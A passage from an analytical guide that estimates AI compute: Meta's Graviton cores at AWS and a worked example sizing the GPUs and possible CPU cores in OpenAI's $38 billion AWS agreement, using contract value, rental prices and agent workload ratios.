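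The share of cores running at the end of 2026 is estimated mainly from timing. According to Jassy's letter, AWS usually starts billing customers for equipment 6 to 24 months after paying for it. Hardware that AWS bought only after signing would therefore start earning revenue in late October at the earliest, although AWS may well have ordered chips in advance. If the deployment began when Graviton5 became generally available and rose evenly over 18 months, 37% of the cores would be running on December 31. The share would be 56% with a 12-month build-up and 19% with a three-year one. A range of 15% to 80%, with a median of 35%, allows for a later start or an earlier one on Graviton4.

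Multiplying the medians gives about 16 million running cores. The two uncertainties should partly offset each other, because a larger order would take AWS longer to fill. With a correlation of −0.3 between them, the 90% interval is 6.5 to 41 million cores. Treating the uncertainties as independent would widen it to 5.5 to 49 million.

| Quantity | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cores in the initial deployment | 47 million | 22–90 million |
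| Chips in the initial deployment | 270,000 | 115,000–510,000 |
| Cores running at the end of 2026 | 16 million | 6.5–41 million |

These figures leave out the option to expand and the new agreement from October. If that agreement is for more Graviton cores, it would raise the total on order, but it would probably add few running cores before the end of the year because AWS is short of capacity.

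## Worked example: OpenAI's GPUs and CPUs at AWS

Unlike Meta's, OpenAI's agreement of November 3, 2025, has a published price of $38 billion, so an estimator can check the number of GPUs against it. The number of CPUs is harder to estimate, because OpenAI didn't say what it meant by a CPU and hasn't committed to using them.

Only the GPUs belong in the central estimate. OpenAI described the CPUs as something it could "expand to", and kept the ability to expand "into 2027 and beyond" without naming a quantity. Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* correctly called the CPUs an option, but described them as "tens of millions of other types of chips". The tests below show that this reading is almost certainly wrong.

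### Testing the GPU count against the money

Spread evenly over seven years, $38 billion is $5.4 billion a year. At the August 2025 rental prices of $3.30 an hour for a GB200 GPU and $3.96 for a GB300, that would pay for about 188,000 GB200s or 156,000 GB300s. Both numbers are below 200,000, the bottom of the strict range for "hundreds of thousands".

Payments are unlikely to be equal every year, though, because AWS planned to install the hardware over 14 months. If payments rise steadily during that time and then stay level, the full rate is $38 billion ÷ (7 − 0.58), or $5.9 billion a year. OpenAI might also pay for the GPUs in less than seven years. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis as calling five-year cloud contracts typical, and AI chips may not last much longer than that.

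By contrast, the phrase "continued growth over the next seven years" suggests a lower estimate for the first GPUs. If part of the $38 billion pays for hardware that AWS adds later, less is left for them.

| Payment pattern | Yearly payment | If all GB200 | If all GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over seven years | $5.4 billion | 188,000 | 156,000 |
| Rising for 14 months, then level | $5.9 billion | 205,000 | 171,000 |
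| Growing 10% a year (first year shown) | $4.0 billion | 139,000 | 115,000 |
| All within five years | $7.6 billion | 263,000 | 219,000 |
| Rising for 14 months, with prices 30% lower | $5.9 billion | 293,000 | 244,000 |

The last row allows for a discount because the August prices are for three-year rentals, and a customer who signs for seven years should pay less. The size of the discount is a guess. For the deal to cover 364,000 GPUs, the median of the low-tilted reading of the phrase, the price would have to be about $1.86 per GPU-hour at the rate of $5.9 billion a year. That is 44% below the GB200 price and 53% below the GB300 price.

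The contract's value practically rules out the highest GPU counts the phrase could mean. At a million GPUs, AWS would collect $38,000 per GPU over the whole contract, about what Nvidia charges for the GPU alone, and would still have to pay for the building and years of electricity. At 500,000 GPUs, it would collect $76,000 per GPU, which is low but possible.

Prices from 2026 would give a much lower count. SpaceX's deal with Google works out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, and at that rate $5.4 billion a year would pay for only 54,000 GPUs. That is too few to be described as "hundreds of thousands", so OpenAI presumably locked in something close to 2025 prices. Any GPUs it adds in 2027 may cost more.

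To turn all this into a range, the estimator can give each uncertain quantity a 90% interval and use the lognormal shortcut:

| Factor | Low end | High end | Log spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment at full deployment | $4.0 billion | $7.6 billion | 0.20 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $2.00 | $3.90 | 0.20 |
| Adjustment for what the $38 billion covers | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.21 |

The adjustment is below 1 if some of the money pays for storage, separate CPU servers or other services. It is above 1 if $38 billion is a minimum, as Axios's wording "at least $38 billion" suggests. Together the factors give a median of about 225,000 GPUs, with a 90% interval of 126,000 to 400,000.

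### Which GPUs did OpenAI count?

The names GB200 and GB300 strictly refer to superchips with two GPUs each, so the unit needs checking. If OpenAI had counted superchips, even 200,000 of them would contain 400,000 GPUs, the most the money could pay for. A count of dies would fit the money better, since 225,000 GPU packages contain 450,000 dies. Jensen Huang had counted Blackwell GPUs by die in a speech six days earlier.

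Still, OpenAI was describing AWS's product, and AWS counts packages when it lists four GPUs for its GB200 instance, so the best guess is that OpenAI counted packages too. OpenAI may instead have counted dies or used loose wording, and both possibilities are reasons to keep some probability on 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs.

### What AWS could install

In its first-quarter results for 2026, Amazon said that more than half of the 2.1 million AI chips it had landed in the past year were Trainiums. That leaves at most about a million Nvidia GPUs, or 1.2 million over 14 months at the same pace. An order for 250,000 would take about a fifth of them, and an order for a million would leave few for AWS's other customers. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported an installation rate that works out to about 2.25 million chips a year, so the pace was only slightly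 higher by October.

Amazon can't have had many spare GPUs for OpenAI when the companies announced the deal. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell packages by then. Amazon accounted for around 9% of Nvidia's data center sales, which suggests about 270,000 packages for all of AWS, including those not yet installed. The release said OpenAI could start "immediately", but it could probably start on only a small part of the eventual total.

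AWS has since made larger claims. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying on December 1 that the company has "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" and will add 2 million more over two years. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, in which Microsoft bought more than twice as much from Nvidia as Amazon did. Amazon may have caught up in 2026, or Garman may have counted differently. The 2 million GPUs are for 2027 and 2028, according to TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs*, so they matter for OpenAI's later growth but not for the 2026 target.

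### Three readings of "tens of millions of CPUs"

Axios took the phrase to mean whole processors. Manufacturers worldwide ship about 12 to 15 million servers a year. Most have one or two CPUs, which makes very roughly 25 million CPUs a year. Twenty million would be most of a year's output, and 45 million would be nearly two years' output. Even if the true figure for 2026 were twice as high, AWS couldn't offer one customer that many.

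The price is just as implausible. If OpenAI spent the entire $38 billion on 20 million processors, it would pay about three cents an hour for each, while the list price of a whole Graviton5 is $9.39 an hour. Even if the option cost extra, 20 million processors at list price would cost $1.6 trillion a year.

If "CPUs" means cores, 20 to 100 million of them would be about 104,000 to 520,000 Graviton5 chips, a large but possible order. Two later agreements support this reading. Meta's deal was for "tens of millions of Graviton cores", and Amazon used the same words for Anthropic, which committed more than $100 billion over ten years for Trainium and Graviton capacity. Amazon seems to measure CPU deals of this size in cores. The OpenAI release came five months before Meta's, so the companies may not have settled on careful wording yet.

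The phrase could also mean vCPUs, which cloud customers often shorten to "CPUs". The distinction doesn't affect the core count on Graviton, AWS's Grace systems or its recent AMD instances, where each vCPU is a core. But if AWS used Intel processors with two threads per core, 20 million vCPUs would be only 10 million cores. Nvidia's Vera CPUs also have two threads per core, and AWS began offering systems with them on December 1, 2026, according to Haranas.

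| Reading | Physical cores | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, with 72 to 192 cores each | 1.4–19 billion | Practically impossible |
| Cores | 20–100 million | Most likely |
| vCPUs, one per core | 20–100 million | Likely, and the same in practice |
| vCPUs, two per core | 10–50 million | Possible |

### Could the host CPUs account for the phrase?

Some of these cores come with the GPUs. GB200 systems at AWS have 36 Grace cores per GPU, so 200,000 GPUs come with 7.2 million cores and a million GPUs with 36 million. OpenAI wrote that it could expand "to" tens of millions, not "by" tens of millions, so the total could include the host CPUs.

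The host cores would reach 20 million on their own only if the deal covered at least 556,000 GPUs, which is more than the money would pay for. With 250,000 GPUs, there are 9 million host cores, so AWS would have to add 11 million cores, or about 57,000 Graviton5 chips, to reach 20 million. To reach 45 million, it would have to add 36 million cores, or nearly 190,000 chips.

The release also says the CPUs are for rapidly scaling "agentic workloads". OpenAI gets the host CPUs whether or not it runs agents, so the phrase probably refers to separate CPU servers.

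Eleven million Graviton5 cores would cost $4.7 billion a year at list price, or $1.9 billion with a 60% discount. Even the discounted figure is about a third of OpenAI's yearly payment for the whole agreement. The $38 billion therefore can't cover many separate CPUs unless it covers far fewer GPUs than OpenAI announced, and OpenAI would have to pay extra for most of the option.

### How many cores the agents would need

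If OpenAI runs agents on these GPUs, the number of CPU cores should be related to the number of GPUs. A rough model needs three inputs: how many agents one GPU can serve at a time, how many cores each agent needs while running its tools, and what share of its time an agent spends running tools.

**cores per GPU = agents per GPU × cores per agent × tool share ÷ (1 − tool share)**

The last part of the estimate is the number of agents running tools for each agent using the model. If tools take half of an agent's time, the two groups are the same size.

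One GB300 served 57.5 coding agents in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, and Meta gives each of its Muse agents two cores. Raj and colleagues measured a coding agent that spent 25% to 65% of its time running code, depending partly on the machine. The results are:

- Low tool share: 57.5 × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 38 cores per GPU
- High tool share: 57.5 × 2 × 0.65 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 214 cores per GPU

This assumes that all 57.5 agents were using the model at once, and that an agent releases its cores when it isn't running a tool. If each agent keeps its two cores the whole time, the results rise to about 153 and 329. The inputs come from three different systems, so the estimates are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

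| Basis | Cores per GPU | Cores for 250,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Host CPUs in a GB200 system | 36 | 9 million |
| The model above | 38–214 | 10–53 million |
| Arm and The Next Platform, data centers today | 50–60 | 13–15 million |
| Intel's forecast of one CPU per GPU, with 128-core CPUs | 128 | 32 million |
| Arm's forecast for agents | 200–240 | 50–60 million |
| The production cluster in *SwarmX* | About 1,000 or more | 250 million or more |

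Arm and Intel sell CPUs, and several of Raj's colleagues work at Intel, so most of this evidence comes from people with an interest in high numbers. The experiment by Adiletta and colleagues suggests lower numbers, at least for command-line tasks, because extra cores barely made their agents faster. The cluster in *SwarmX* shows that a much higher ratio is possible, but at that ratio OpenAI would need more than "tens of millions" of cores.

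Although these figures vary, they help show whether the 20 million are cores or processors. Twenty million cores would be 80 per GPU, which is well within the range. If they were processors, there would be 80 processors per GPU, whereas Intel's own finance chief talks of one.

The ratio can't determine the number of cores more precisely. OpenAI said it would also use the GPUs to train models and run ChatGPT, which may need few CPUs for tools. It could also use AWS's CPUs for agents whose models run in other clouds, where it has most of its GPUs.

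### What changed in 2026

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Amazon expanded the agreement by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI committed to using about two gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 capacity, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions (OpenAI, 2026). *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by August and held about 5% of OpenAI.

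The investment makes OpenAI more likely to meet its original commitment. When the companies announced the first deal, Axios pointed out that OpenAI had promised its partners more than $1.4 trillion without explaining how it would raise the money. Amazon has now given OpenAI more than the $38 billion it committed to in that deal.

The expansion's new commitment is for Trainium chips, so treating the full $138 billion from both agreements as GPU spending would overstate the number of GPUs. Dividing that total over eight years at the GB200 price would give almost 600,000, including GPUs that the new commitment doesn't cover. If each Trainium chip draws between 870 watts, like Trainium2, and 1,670 watts, like Google's TPUv7, two gigawatts would power 1.2 to 2.3 million of them.

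Trainium also seems much cheaper per gigawatt. The expansion averages $12.5 billion a year, or $6.3 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $13.8 billion per gigawatt for GB200s at the August 2025 price. A slow build-up would raise later payments above the average and narrow this gap. On the other hand, OpenAI wrote only that the expansion "includes" the Trainium capacity, so some of the money could pay for other things, such as CPUs.

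None of the Trainium capacity counts toward 2026, because Amazon says it "begins ramping in 2027". Haranas reports that AWS expects the first large Trainium4 systems in the second half of that year. This fits Jassy's shareholder letter, in which Amazon expected much of its 2026 spending on AWS to bring in revenue only in 2027 and 2028.

In late October, Amazon listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since July. OpenAI may have taken up part of its CPU option, but AWS had little left to sell. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Jassy had said AWS's capacity was booked for the rest of the year and most of 2027.

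### Evidence of what is running

Neither company seems to have published a count of the GPUs that OpenAI is using at AWS, and we can't infer one from AWS's revenue. That revenue was $46.0 billion in the third quarter, about $13 billion more than a year earlier. OpenAI would pay about $1.5 billion a quarter at the contract's full rate, which is too little to tell from AWS's total whether the whole contract is running or almost none of it.

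In September, Epoch AI named Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main cloud suppliers in 2026, but not AWS. OpenAI almost certainly accounted for 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion of first-quarter revenue, or $400 million. If AWS had been adding GPUs evenly since November, OpenAI would have paid it about $370 million in the same quarter, and much more by the summer. The omission of AWS therefore weakly suggests that it added GPUs more slowly at first, although Epoch AI may just have been naming the best-known suppliers.

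Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to AI models, is a poor guide to how many GPUs OpenAI rents from AWS. OpenAI (2026) said on December 1 that its models had been on Bedrock for less than six months and had grown faster there than any other provider's. But the hardware behind Bedrock serves Amazon's customers, and AWS may well count it separately from the GPUs that OpenAI rents.

### The estimate

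The wording and the money are separate evidence about the number of GPUs, so the estimator can multiply the two distributions and rescale the result. For the wording, this example assigns 85% probability to the strict range, tilted toward the low end, and 15% to the range from 100,000 to 200,000. The combined median is about 250,000 GPUs, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 410,000. Using only the strict range would raise the median slightly, to 265,000, and the bottom of the interval much more, to just over 200,000.

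The companies aim to have all of the chips running by December 31, 2026. Because AWS is short of capacity and there are signs of a slow start, the example uses a median share of 75%, with a range of 50% to 100%. A larger order would take longer to install, which again suggests a correlation of about −0.3 between order size and the share running.

| Quantity | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
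| GPUs in the commitment | 250,000 | 150,000–410,000 |
| Their capacity, in H100e | 630,000 | 380,000–1.0 million |
| GPUs running at the end of 2026 | 190,000 | 110,000–320,000 |
| Their capacity, in H100e | 470,000 | 280,000–790,000 |
| Host CPU cores running at the end of 2026 | 7 million | 4–11 million |

The running GPUs would equal about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If its fleet has tripled since then, as Epoch AI thinks likely, AWS's GPUs would supply less than a tenth of its current capacity.

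The central estimate for separate CPU servers is zero. In a high scenario, OpenAI uses the option and has 20 to 100 million cores at AWS, including the host CPUs. OpenAI has perhaps a 5% chance of reaching even 20 million by the end of 2026, because AWS has little spare capacity and has promised a lot of Graviton capacity to Meta and Anthropic. The option could matter much more from late 2027, when AWS should have unsold capacity.
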